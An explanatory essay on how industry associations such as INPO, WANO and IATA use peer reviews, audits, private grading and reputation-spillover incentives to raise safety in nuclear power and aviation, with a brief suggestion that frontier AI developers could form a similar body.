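# How industry associations such as WANO and IATA raised safety standards in nuclear power and aviation, and what that suggests for AI governance

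## Who is responsible for safety in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries whose accidents can kill large numbers of people have formed associations to check their members' safety. The member firms own, fund and govern these associations. The two best-known examples are in nuclear power and aviation. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends experienced staff from some stations to examine others. Most large airlines belong to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which makes a safety audit a condition of membership. Neither association can fine a firm or take away its operating licence, as governments can. Each works alongside national regulators and an organisation that governments set up for its industry.

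### Firms, regulators and international bodies

Responsibility for safety is divided among three layers. The bottom layer is the firm that runs the reactor or flies the aircraft. The middle layer is the national regulator, a state agency that licenses the firm, inspects it and can punish it. The top layer is international and includes both organisations of governments and associations of firms. The table lists the organisations in each layer for the Byron power station in Illinois and Xiamen Airlines in China.

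| | Byron power station | Xiamen Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Operating firm | Constellation | Xiamen Airlines |
| National regulator | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Civil Aviation Administration of China |
| International organisation of governments | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Association of firms | WANO, and within the United States the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | IATA |

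The operating firm carries the main responsibility. INPO's contribution to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* states that both organisations consider each licence holder solely responsible for running its plants safely. The other bodies in the table write requirements, check and advise, but a utility is still responsible for an accident even if an inspector found nothing wrong.

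### The five organisations

ICAO and IATA are easy to confuse because they were founded within about a year of each other and both have their head office in Montreal. Governments created ICAO through the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO is a United Nations agency of 193 countries, whose governments fund and direct it, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization*, an entry on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site. Its staff help governments agree on technical standards, which each government then writes into its own regulations. ICAO describes interpreting and applying the standards as a sovereign responsibility of each state's authorities.

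IATA belongs to its member airlines, which pay dues and govern it through an annual general meeting. Fifty-seven airlines founded it in Havana in April 1945. IATA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) now lists over 370 members in 131 countries and territories, which carry some 85% of scheduled traffic. Safety is only one of its jobs. IATA calls itself the trade association for the world's airlines. It also argues their case to governments, and its settlement systems processed some $492 billion in payments in 2025.

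The IAEA, in Vienna, is the nuclear counterpart of ICAO. Its Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, and its roughly 180 member states fund it. Its purpose is broader than safety. The IAEA's *PROSPER Guidelines* (2022) reprints the Statute's principal objective, which is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. The agency also sends expert teams to review the safety of power stations, but only when a government asks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

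INPO is a purely American body, founded by the US nuclear utilities in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. INPO counted 22 members in January 2025, in its part of the NRC report, and TerraPower has joined since (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has, supply most of an operating budget of about $110 million. Chief executives of the member utilities sit on the board. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, borrows others from the utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time, and expected to draw on some 650 more people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Many of the people who examine American plants therefore come from other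 plants and go back to them.

WANO applies the INPO model worldwide. Operators held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Today it has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors, though World Nuclear News's *WANO urges early membership for SMR projects* put the number of reactors at 429. Membership is voluntary, and members pay annual fees to the London office and at least one regional centre, according to WANO's *Who are our members*. The regional centres are in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a fifth is in preparation in Shanghai. WANO appears to have a narrower purpose than IATA. WANO's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit body that neither regulates the nuclear industry nor advocates for it.

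The two nuclear associations overlap. INPO represents all the American operators inside WANO and runs WANO's Atlanta centre. The centre's members include utilities in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and two Chinese companies, China Huaneng Group and State Power Investment Corporation. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that INPO does exactly the same work at Koeberg in South Africa as at Byron in Illinois.

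Three accidents shaped the nuclear bodies:

- 1979: Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The fuel in an almost new reactor suffered severe damage. The US utilities founded INPO the same year.
- 1986: Chernobyl, in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. The accident happened in April, and planning for WANO began the following year.
- 2011: Fukushima Daiichi, Japan. In March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake set off a tsunami that flooded the plant. The accident rates as level 7, the top of the international scale. WANO's members afterwards agreed to more frequent reviews and widened what the reviewers look at.

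### Rules, standards, inspections, audits and peer reviews

A rule is a requirement with the force of law, and Byron's operator has to obey many. In 2009, the NRC issued a rule that requires every power reactor operator to protect from attack the computer systems that matter for safety, security and emergency response, and to submit its plan for doing so to the NRC for approval.

An inspection, in the strict sense, is the state's check that a firm obeys the rules. Between 2017 and 2021, NRC inspectors examined the full cybersecurity programmes at the American plants. They found some shortcomings, all of very low significance, which the NRC handled under its enforcement procedures. Such an inspection can be thorough, but it covers only what the rules require. INPO likewise says that the NRC's work in general is to check compliance in very specific areas.

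Industry standards describe good practice and usually go beyond what the law requires. The main one in nuclear power is a set of performance objectives and criteria that INPO and WANO publish jointly, covering 15 areas of a station's work. WANO intends the objectives for every reactor technology and every culture, and its fact sheet *Performance Objectives* (2024) calls them the international "gold standard" for commercial nuclear power. INPO adds standards as weaknesses come to light. In 2024 it issued one on staff proficiency and another on resilience against outside threats such as extreme weather. No regulator will prosecute Byron's operator merely for falling short of these standards, but INPO expects the operator to correct the shortfall.

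In a peer review, experienced people from other firms in the same industry measure a firm against such a standard. WANO's *Peer review* describes an independent team from outside the organisation that examines a station's operations in depth and then reports on its strengths and the areas where it should improve. WANO has moved towards one review every four years, with a follow-up after two. At Byron, the person who reviews maintenance might well manage maintenance at a competitor's plant. INPO's teams draw on their own experience and their knowledge of the best practice elsewhere, as well as the written standard. This leaves a good deal to judgement, and two competent teams could list different strengths and areas for improvement at the same station.

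An audit leaves less to judgement, because auditors check whether the firm meets each item on a written list of requirements. As a member of IATA, Xiamen Airlines has to pass the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which accredited outside auditors carry out. The airline is also subject to government rules and inspections, as Byron is. For example, governments have agreed at ICAO that every state must regulate pilot fatigue. The Chinese regulator does this by limiting flying hours, and its inspectors can check the airline's rosters against the limits. The IOSA audit is in addition to this government oversight, and its auditors answer to a programme that the airlines' own association runs.

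The organisations use the words "standard", "audit" and "peer review" inconsistently. ICAO addresses its standards to governments, and an airline has to follow one only once its own state has made it a rule. ICAO also audits states, not airlines. The IAEA's "peer reviews" differ from visits by fellow operators because the teams include staff from regulators and go to a plant at the government's request.

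Regulation and industry standards also overlap in at least one area, staff training. American law requires nuclear plants to train their staff properly, and the industry took on much of the checking decades ago. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which works within INPO's training academy, decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of a plant's training programmes. Three of the five members who sit for each decision must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC reviews the process every year to confirm that it still meets the intent of the training requirement. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only INPO activity tied directly to NRC regulation.

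### What a firm risks when it lets rivals in

Peer review is a strange thing for a company to volunteer for. INPO itself describes its evaluations as intrusive, and the reports concentrate on what is wrong. A utility has several reasons to keep such a list from existing at all:

- Competitors could exploit it. Some American utilities now compete with one another, and INPO has to tell its members not to use its information for commercial advantage.
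- The plants' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives copies of the evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay.
- If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal regulation and the utility has not reported it, INPO will make sure that the NRC hears of it.
- A report that leaked could end up in court or in the newspapers.

Every commercial nuclear operator in the world has joined WANO. The association says so, as does the IAEA, an outside body, in *Operators*. Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International that having every operator join voluntarily "speaks volumes". Universal membership is impressive, but I would not take it as proof that members are candid.

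WANO's membership is impressive, but it does not show that the members are candid, because joining costs little compared with the other expenses of running a reactor. The World Nuclear Association put WANO's fees, even after the increase that followed Fukushima, at about 5% of what a typical utility pays for insurance.

Firms accept the risk of a review in large part because WANO does not publish its reports. Prozesky defended this by arguing that national regulators already make sure plants meet the minimum, while WANO's teams look for the gap between a plant and the best practice, and that staff would stop talking frankly to reviewers if the public could read the results. José Gago, who later became WANO's chairman, made much the same case in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the people who run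 the system, and secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the reviewers were hard or lenient. Secrecy also only makes a review less harmful to the firm. Operators say they want reviews because an accident at any plant harms all the others.

The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few rival firms, chiefly in the United States and China, hold much of the knowledge about how these models fail. Governments have only begun to write rules for them, and no intergovernmental body does for AI what ICAO does for aviation. An association of the firms could in principle start work sooner than a treaty organisation, and it could include both Chinese and American companies, as WANO includes nuclear operators from both countries. It is much less certain that the firms would join. INPO and WANO each formed after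 a reactor accident that alarmed the whole industry, and the hope is to have such a body for AI before an accident on that scale.

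## Why competitors police each other's safety

When one firm has a serious accident, customers, voters and politicians often lose trust in its whole industry. This damage to other firms' reputations, called reputation spillover, gives each firm a selfish reason to care how safely its rivals operate.

Spillover happens because outsiders see little of what happens inside a firm. People who cannot tell whether their local chemical plant is well run tend to assume that it resembles the one that has just exploded. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, say that such firms share a "reputation commons", by analogy with a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest. Governments often treat an industry as one unit too. When the US government could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the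 clean-up.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 wrecked one reactor but put every American nuclear utility under suspicion. Bill Lee of Duke Power, INPO's founding chairman, drew the lesson that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Lee gave a fuller account to the US nuclear regulator on 11 March 1980, recorded in the transcript *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He said that by April and May 1979 many people in the industry had seen that the utilities needed a way to help each other focus on safety. He admitted that the utilities had been wrong to equate safety with obeying the regulations. If a plant could satisfy its regulator and still have a ruinous accident, a utility could not rely on the regulator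 to protect it from the effects of other utilities' accidents.

The utilities moved quickly. According to a National Academies volume, an industry committee recommended the new institute and a steering group developed the plan. Lee co-chaired the group with Jack Pfister of the Salt River Project, who was also president of the association of publicly owned utilities. Six of the regulator's staff attended a planning meeting on 17 August. One of them, Mattson (1979), wrote afterwards that the meeting had strengthened his support for the idea. By 5 September, Loftness (1979), of the utilities' research institute, had sent the regulator's chairman a draft plan.

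At the time of Lee's briefing, INPO had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and a budget of $11 million for its first full year. Its president, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. He told the regulator that some plants were better run than others, and that INPO would support any utility that needed help. He planned from the start to borrow staff from the utilities, as INPO still does. A utility that lent a good employee would get back someone who had seen good and bad practice at many plants.

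Besides fearing for the industry's reputation, the utilities probably also feared regulation. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that firms in self-regulating industries worry that government will impose more onerous rules if they do nothing. In December 1979 President Carter had called on the nuclear industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. Lee insisted that the utilities had started INPO on their own initiative. The dates support his claim, although he was speaking to a regulator he had good reason to impress.

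The utilities also had direct financial ties to one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, reactor owners share the cost of compensation when an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. The blogger Devanney argues that this pooling drove the utilities to set up INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a fierce critic of the regulator, but the transcript supports part of his argument. Lee said that the utilities were forming a new insurance group to cover the cost of replacement power after an accident, and that INPO would eventually certify which utilities were eligible. A utility could therefore have had reason to join INPO even if the public had blamed only the owner of Three Mile Island.

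In a set of slides titled *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence after the Three Mile Island accident. The accident cannot account for all of that, because American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before it happened, but the figures give an idea of how much the industry had at stake.

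### Chernobyl and the founding of WANO

INPO could do nothing about plants outside the United States whose operators did not want its help. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed how much this mattered. Western utilities did not use the Soviet reactor's design and could truthfully say that the same accident could not happen at their own plants, but this did little to reassure the public. According to WANO's short history of itself, *Safety is everyone's business*, operators concluded that an event at one plant affected every plant. In May 1989 they met in Moscow to found WANO, which included operators from both sides of the Cold War.

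An accident in one country can put operators in another out of business. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to phase out its existing nuclear plants. The owners of those plants had no part in the accident, and German regulators had no power over the Japanese operator. The German companies could press for better safety at plants abroad through an international association of operators, though this did not protect them from the phase-out.

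### A worked example

An invented example shows why it can make sense for firms to help a competitor. Suppose an industry has 50 firms. An accident at one of them would cost that firm $10 billion and, through reputation spillover, cost each of the other 49 firms $0.5 billion. One firm has a worn-out safety system. Repairing it would cost $20 million and cut the probability of an accident by 0.001.

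| Who gains from the repair | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The owner | 0.001 × $10bn = $10m |
| Each of the other 49 firms | 0.001 × $0.5bn = $0.5m |
| The other 49 firms together | 49 × $0.5m = $24.5m |
| The whole industry | $34.5m |

The repair would cost the owner $20 million and gain it only $10 million, so the owner declines. The industry as a whole would gain $34.5 million, so the repair is worth making. If each of the other firms pays about $204,000, together they cover the owner's $10 million shortfall, and each still comes out almost $300,000 ahead.

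The example also shows why the money should go to the weakest firm. Suppose a well-run plant spent the same $20 million but cut its accident probability by only 0.0001, because it had already fixed the obvious problems. The whole industry would gain $3.45 million, far less than the cost.

Such a bargain faces three obstacles. The other firms have to find out that the safety system is worn out, and the owner doesn't want to tell them. Each firm would also like the other 48 to pay. And if firms expect their competitors to pay for repairs, they may put off repairs they would otherwise have made. An association can deal with the first problem by inspecting its members and with the second by charging dues. The third is a good reason to give a weak plant help from experts and pressure from other chief executives instead of cash, which is roughly what INPO does.

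The bargain also depends on the size of the spillover. If an accident cost each of the other firms less than about $0.2 billion, the repair would no longer be worth $20 million to the industry. If outsiders could tell the firms apart perfectly, the spillover would be zero and no firm would have this reason to help another.

### Reputation collectives and certification clubs

The kind of association firms should want also depends on whether outsiders can tell the firms apart. Ding and Li, in their study of how Chinese nuclear operators and airlines raised their standards, distinguish a reputation collective from a certification club. A reputation collective admits every firm, compares members in private and helps the weakest. A certification club gives a public mark of quality only to firms that meet its standard.

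| | Reputation collective | Certification club |
|---|---|---|
| Is reputation excludable, so that a good firm can keep its good name to itself? | No, all firms share one reputation | Yes, the mark sets good firms apart |
| Who sees how firms compare? | Only the members | Customers and the public |
| What happens to weak links? | The other members help them | The club excludes them |
| Examples | INPO, WANO | ISO 14001, INTERTANKO |

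ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. A company that wants the certificate has an outside auditor check its management system, and can show the certificate to customers if it passes. The company loses nothing if a competitor fails the audit, and its own certificate is worth more if some competitors do not have one.

INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, admits only owners that meet its conditions, which include insurance and technical inspection of their ships. An owner it rejects can still operate, but the oil companies that hire tankers can take their cargo elsewhere. These companies choose among individual owners and ships, so an owner with a good record has a chance of being paid for it.

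Barnett and King list four conditions for a certification club to work. Joining must be too costly for poor performers but worth the expense for good ones, someone credible must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. The last condition is especially hard to meet in nuclear power. Households receive electricity from well-run and badly run reactors through the same grid, and a government that turns against nuclear power may close them all. Publishing a ranking could make matters worse, because journalists would focus on the lowest-ranked plant and the alarm would spread to the others.

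Expelling a bad operator would not help much either. The plant would keep running, and few people would remember after an accident that WANO had expelled its owner. The other operators would also lose their best way of finding out what was wrong there.

These are ideal types. INPO's planned role in insurance was closer to a certification club, because a utility that failed to satisfy INPO could have become ineligible for insurance. An association can also switch from one type to the other, as Ding and Li say Euro Chlor, the association of European chlorine producers, did. Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, studied how these companies tried to restore their reputation after critics accused them of being unsafe. They argue that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, which means that the poorest contributor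 sets the level for everyone. On this view, once the public judges chlorine by its worst producer, the better producers gain little by shutting that producer out and more by helping it improve.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

The founders' statements show that nuclear executives believed in spillover. Researchers can measure it with share prices, because investors should value a company less if they expect a competitor's accident to bring it tighter regulation or lost sales. Barnett and King cite a 1983 study by Hill and Schneeweis, which found that electric utility shares as a group lost value after Three Mile Island. They also cite research finding that one drug company's product recall cut the share prices of 50 rivals by about 1%.

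Barnett and King's study covers the American chemical industry from 1980 to 2000. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In response, the American industry's trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care at the end of 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Barnett and King could therefore compare spillovers before the disaster, between the disaster and the start of Responsible Care, and after the programme began.

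They collected 92 accidents that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they looked at the shares of other companies with chemical operations, from a sample of 735 firms. They estimated how each share should have moved given how the whole stock market moved, and added up the difference between the actual and expected movements over five days. The table gives the results for companies in the same branch of the industry as the accident.

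| Period | Loss to other firms from an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care (1990–2000) | Negligible |

A loss of 1.1% is large for a company that did nothing wrong. Across the whole period, the companies that had the accidents lost an average of about 1.4% per accident.

The theory of reputation spillover predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thinner than the number of firms suggests. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the figure of 0.3% is based on few accidents. A comparison over time within one industry also cannot rule out every other change around 1990 as an explanation. Barnett and King did test whether the decline came from people forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not account for it.

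A more serious difficulty is that Responsible Care may have protected the industry's reputation without making its plants safer. Accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme had started. But earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and at first no outsider certified that members followed the programme's rules. Members held thousands of plant tours, and their association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King think this openness reassured people, so that a later accident alarmed them less, though they did not measure how much the companies communicated. Firms that fear for their reputation can evidently spend money on public relations instead of safety. WANO has less scope for this because it keeps its reviews private. Private reviews can do little to calm the public, so their main value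 to the industry must be in preventing accidents.

### Evidence from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, found no sign that the public blamed oil companies in general, even though all petrol is much alike.

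McGuire and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate how BP's reputation would have changed without the spill. From survey ratings of hundreds of brands, they built a weighted mixture whose reputation had closely matched BP's before the accident. BP's reputation fell by more than 50 points relative to the mixture, on a scale from -100 to +100. It recovered almost half of the loss within 18 months but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017. They found no comparable change when they repeated the exercise for eight other oil brands, including Shell and Chevron. The other companies' shares showed no statistically significant loss either.

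The result on reputation is fairly convincing, but the result on shares is much weaker because the same method found no significant loss for BP itself. BP paid over $60 billion in settlements and fines, and McGuire and colleagues estimated that its returns fell by about 27% over two years, but their test could not distinguish this fall from ordinary variation among companies. The test would therefore also miss a 1% loss at Chevron.

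Studies of shorter periods point to some spillover. In *Do Peers Get Punished*, a paper in a college journal, Koda (2016) reports that BP's direct competitors lost value. Hunsader, Javine and Dickens, in *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses to Events Surrounding the Deepwater Horizon*, found no significant reaction to the explosion itself. But when the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf, shares fell at the firms directly involved in the accident and at firms that specialised in drilling and servicing wells. Investors in those firms seem to have worried more about what the government would do than about the public's opinion of oil companies.

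### Why some industries have no strong association

Reputation spillover gives each firm a reason to want an association and a reason to let the others pay for it. In the chemical industry, companies outside Responsible Care gained as much protection from it as members did. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, followed the industry for ten years and found evidence that companies took part to keep a generally useful programme alive, not for benefits reserved to members. This is surprising among competitors, and it does not explain why companies elsewhere do not do the same. Barnett and King say that their study does not settle why firms join. One suggestion is that large chemical companies can put pressure on their suppliers because companies in the industry buy so much from each other, but the evidence is a few anecdotes.

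The oil industry did much less after Deepwater Horizon than the nuclear industry had done after Three Mile Island. Chevron and other companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps equipment ready to contain a spill. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, improved its safety standards and set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. None of these steps gave the oil industry an equivalent of INPO. Shell suggested that the accident would not have happened if it had been in charge, whereas Bill Lee had said the opposite about Three Mile Island.

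McGuire and colleagues offer several explanations. The spill did not kill or displace large numbers of people, and the media moved on. Offshore drilling became a partisan issue, so strict new laws were unlikely and the companies had less reason to head them off. Investors may also have punished the industry too lightly for its executives to see a need for collective action. These explanations are plausible, but McGuire and colleagues proposed them after the event and did not test them.

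The nuclear utilities of 1979 also differed from the oil companies of 2010 in that they mostly sold electricity in separate territories and had few trade secrets to protect from one another, while oil companies compete for the same drilling rights. The utilities also shared liability for accidents, and their regulator encouraged them to organise. With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. Researchers have also concentrated on industries that did form associations. Barnett and King chose the chemical industry partly because it had created an association, so their results cannot show how often an industry suffers from spillover and does nothing about it.

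## How nuclear operators review and rank one another

Nuclear operators find out which plants are weak mainly by sending staff to inspect one another's plants. INPO developed this kind of peer review in the United States and grades each plant from 1 to 5 based on the results. WANO adopted the method with slight changes and held its first trial review in February 1992 at the Paks power station in Hungary.

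### A peer review from start to finish

*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes the procedure based on WANO's documents and discussions with its staff. Some timings have since changed, but the main steps are the same in INPO's recent accounts.

The plant formally requests the review, although WANO's members have agreed to have one every few years. WANO then assembles a team of a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area of work, such as operations, maintenance or radiation protection. Teams for American plants have usually had 18 to 25 people, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC report. The reviewers get no payment beyond their direct costs, so WANO depends on the goodwill of the companies that lend them. WANO staff visit the plant in advance, and the plant prepares an information package for each reviewer.

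The review takes about three weeks. The team spends the first week on training and getting to know the plant. The training includes a warning about cultural bias, since people can object strongly to a practice merely because their own plant does it differently.

In the second week the reviewers watch people work. A reviewer who covers maintenance might follow a crew replacing a pump, to see whether the crew follows the procedure and whether a supervisor turns up. The team also watches control-room staff practise handling an emergency in the plant's training simulator. If the dates allow, it observes a fire drill or a refuelling shutdown as well.

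At a daily team meeting, the other reviewers ask "so what?" about each observation. A reviewer who saw an unlabelled valve, for example, has to explain why it matters for safety. Reviewers must write down facts, not opinions, and must not criticise individuals. The team also meets the plant's staff every day so that the staff can correct mistakes.

In the third week the team looks for patterns. Ten small lapses in different departments may have a single cause, such as managers who rarely leave their offices. The team writes up the cause as an "area for improvement".

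INPO and WANO keep such findings secret, but some of INPO's notes on the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania are in the NRC's public files. INPO's president, Zack Pate, attached them to a letter in January 1988, and the utility passed the letter to the NRC. The table traces one finding from the December 1985 evaluation.

| Step | INPO's notes on Peach Bottom |
|---|---|
| Performance objective | Managers and supervisors should monitor and assess the station's activities in order to improve its performance |
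| Observations | Problems in operations, maintenance, radiation protection, housekeeping and the condition of equipment |
| Finding | Managers and supervisors do too little to monitor and coach staff from day to day |
| Recommendation | They should often watch work in progress, insist on the station's policies and make sure that staff correct the problems |

The objective is so broad that no plant could prove it had met it. Reviewers have to judge how much supervision is enough, largely by comparing the plant with others where they have worked. According to Wahlström and colleagues, experienced reviewers notice things that a checklist would miss, but without an explicit theory of what makes a plant safe, it is hard to define what should count as an observation.

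Towards the end of a review, a senior outsider called the exit representative joins the team to check that its members understand and agree on their findings. The team leader later presents the report, which also lists the plant's strengths, to the station manager and the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. At American plants this meeting can come before the final report. Bradshaw (2021), a union official, told his members that 20 evaluators had spent two weeks at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York state. They listed five strengths and two areas for improvement at the exit meeting, and the final report was due about a month later.

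INPO's teams often give the chief executive impressions that they leave out of the report. After the exit meeting at Peach Bottom in January 1985, INPO handed over six such impressions, including that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff.

The utility responds to each area for improvement with specific commitments, and a later team checks whether those commitments have worked. In 2003 WANO followed up after 12 to 18 months, and it now does so after two years. In the United States, INPO makes what it calls a continuum site visit at the two-year point and grades the plant again. The basic team has only four people, but INPO sends more if the plant has been performing poorly.

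Reviewers often find the same problems again on their next visit. Wahlström and colleagues suggest several reasons: the findings may be too abstract for staff to act on, they may reflect organisational dilemmas with no good solution, or the plant may have too much else to do. WANO's staff acknowledged the difficulty and had no clear view of how to solve it.

### The grades

The grades began with INPO's annual workshop for chief executives in 1983, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO had prepared indicators for each station, including its own judgement of the station's overall performance. INPO's board then decided that every evaluation should lead to such a judgement, which INPO would give privately to the chief executive. INPO later turned the judgement into a number.

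INPO grades plants from 1, which means excellent, to 5, which means that the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced. It associates grades 1 and 2 with strong leaders, very reliable equipment and staff who criticise their own work. Plants with grades 3 and 4 may have leaders who set low standards, widespread equipment problems and staff who lack basic knowledge in several areas. By 2007 INPO had not given a 5 for more than ten years, which may be why Bradshaw told his members that the scale ran from 1 to 4.

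INPO has raised its standards over time, so a plant has to keep improving to keep its grade. The number of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed roughly constant up to 2007, even though INPO believed the plants were getting better. The grades are therefore useful for comparing plants in the same year but a poor guide to how safe the industry has become.

### The closed meeting of chief executives

Chief executives learn their own plants' grades at the exit meetings and everyone else's at a private meeting during INPO's annual conference. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees describes how Pate showed the latest grades on slides, with the name of each utility. Pate started with the best plants, whose chief executives were congratulated by the others, and finished with the worst, whose chief executives had to explain what they were doing about their grades.

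The meeting puts pressure on executives whose plants rank low. Nobody enjoys being last in front of people whose respect they want, and these executives had known one another for years. The other executives also have reason to press for answers, because an accident at the worst plant would damage their own companies.

The other companies see a plant's grade but not the detailed report. INPO's chapter in the NRC report lists plant-specific evaluation results among the information members should not share. A chief executive can therefore learn that a competitor's plant has a 4 but not, for example, which of its pumps keep failing.

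### Performance indicators

Peer reviews are years apart and rely on judgement, so the associations also collect numerical performance indicators from every plant. WANO's governors approved its indicator programme in April 1990, two years before the first trial review. The table explains four commonly used indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unit capability factor | The share of its maximum output that a reactor was able to produce, leaving out losses that the plant's managers could not control |
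| Unplanned automatic scrams | How often the protection system shut the reactor down by itself, adjusted to 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year |
| Forced loss rate | The share of output lost to breakdowns and other unplanned causes, outside planned shutdowns |
| Collective radiation exposure | The total radiation dose received by everyone who worked at the plant |

Members can compare a plant with the median, which is the middle plant when all are put in order, and with the best quartile, which is the top quarter. Suppose that 11 plants have the following forced loss rates, in per cent, from best to worst:

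0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.1, 2.8, 3.6, 6.0

Among the 11 plants, the median is the sixth figure, 1.3%, and the best quartile ends at the third, 0.5%. A plant at 2.1% ranks eighth and would have to cut its losses by 1.6 percentage points to reach the best quartile. For a reactor that runs all year, that is nearly six days of full output. The plant's managers know this target is possible because three other plants have already reached it.

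Comparison works less well when most plants have the same figure. In the early 1980s a typical American plant had six automatic scrams a year, but by 2007 most had none. The median and the best quartile are then both zero, so a single unlucky scram can put a good plant in the bottom half. Scram counts are still useful for spotting trends across the industry. INPO noticed an increase in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and worked with utilities to reverse it.

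The capability factor also matters commercially, because a plant that runs without interruption earns more money. A plant usually runs that way because its equipment is reliable, but managers could also raise the figure for a while by putting off maintenance. This is one reason the associations still send reviewers to plants.

Since 2014 INPO has combined the indicators with its other information to follow plants between visits. Each of its monitoring leaders watches about six stations and sends their managers a report twice a quarter. INPO plots each station's current performance against its ability to keep improving, and uses the results to decide how closely to follow it:

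- Monitoring is for the best stations, which have only routine contact with INPO.
- Augmented monitoring is for good stations with some weaknesses. They need a detailed improvement plan, and INPO steps in with help if progress is too slow.
- Full monitoring is for stations that pose a higher risk to the industry and generally cannot recover without outside help.

This saves effort at good plants, but it relies on INPO noticing when one of them starts to decline.

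### New plants, head offices and support missions

A plant has its first peer review before it starts up. Staff who have spent years on a building site have to learn to run a reactor, and mistakes are much easier to correct before the reactor is running. WANO also offers help earlier, during construction. Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that it had found a need to engage with newcomers sooner. He said that a company in a country that has never had nuclear power needs far more support than an experienced operator building another reactor.

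Reviewers also examine company headquarters, because a plant manager cannot fix a problem if headquarters refuses to pay for the repair. INPO reviews American utilities' headquarters every six years and checks progress about halfway between reviews. It looks at how a company directs its stations, manages risk and pays for major modifications. It also examines support functions such as personnel and fuel supply.

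A support mission is meant to help a plant, not grade it. If a plant has trouble with a maintenance task, INPO sends someone from another plant that does the task especially well. Members usually ask for the visit, but INPO may suggest one, and the weakest plants have priority. WANO spreads good practice in a similar way. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, say that a practice should be called a best practice only once it has worked at more than one plant and others can adapt it to their own conditions.

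INPO can also send specialists to look at a single type of equipment across the industry. Failures of main generators, the machines that turn a turbine's rotation into electricity, doubled between 1999 and 2003. In 2004 INPO began visiting plants to see how they maintained their generators, and by 2007 it reported that the trend had stabilised. In 2006 it made 54 specialist visits of various kinds, compared with 33 full reviews of American plants.

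### What makes a poor grade hurt

A chief executive could in principle put up with an embarrassing meeting once a year. INPO has several ways of making this uncomfortable.

If a utility will not fix a serious safety problem, INPO's president raises it with the chief executive and then, if necessary, with the board of directors. This may be the first time the directors hear that the rest of the industry considers their plant dangerous.

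A poor grade can also raise the utility's insurance premiums. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility, which would make it harder for the utility to get any insurance and therefore to keep its reactors running. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to do this. That could mean the threat works, or that INPO would be very reluctant to carry it out.

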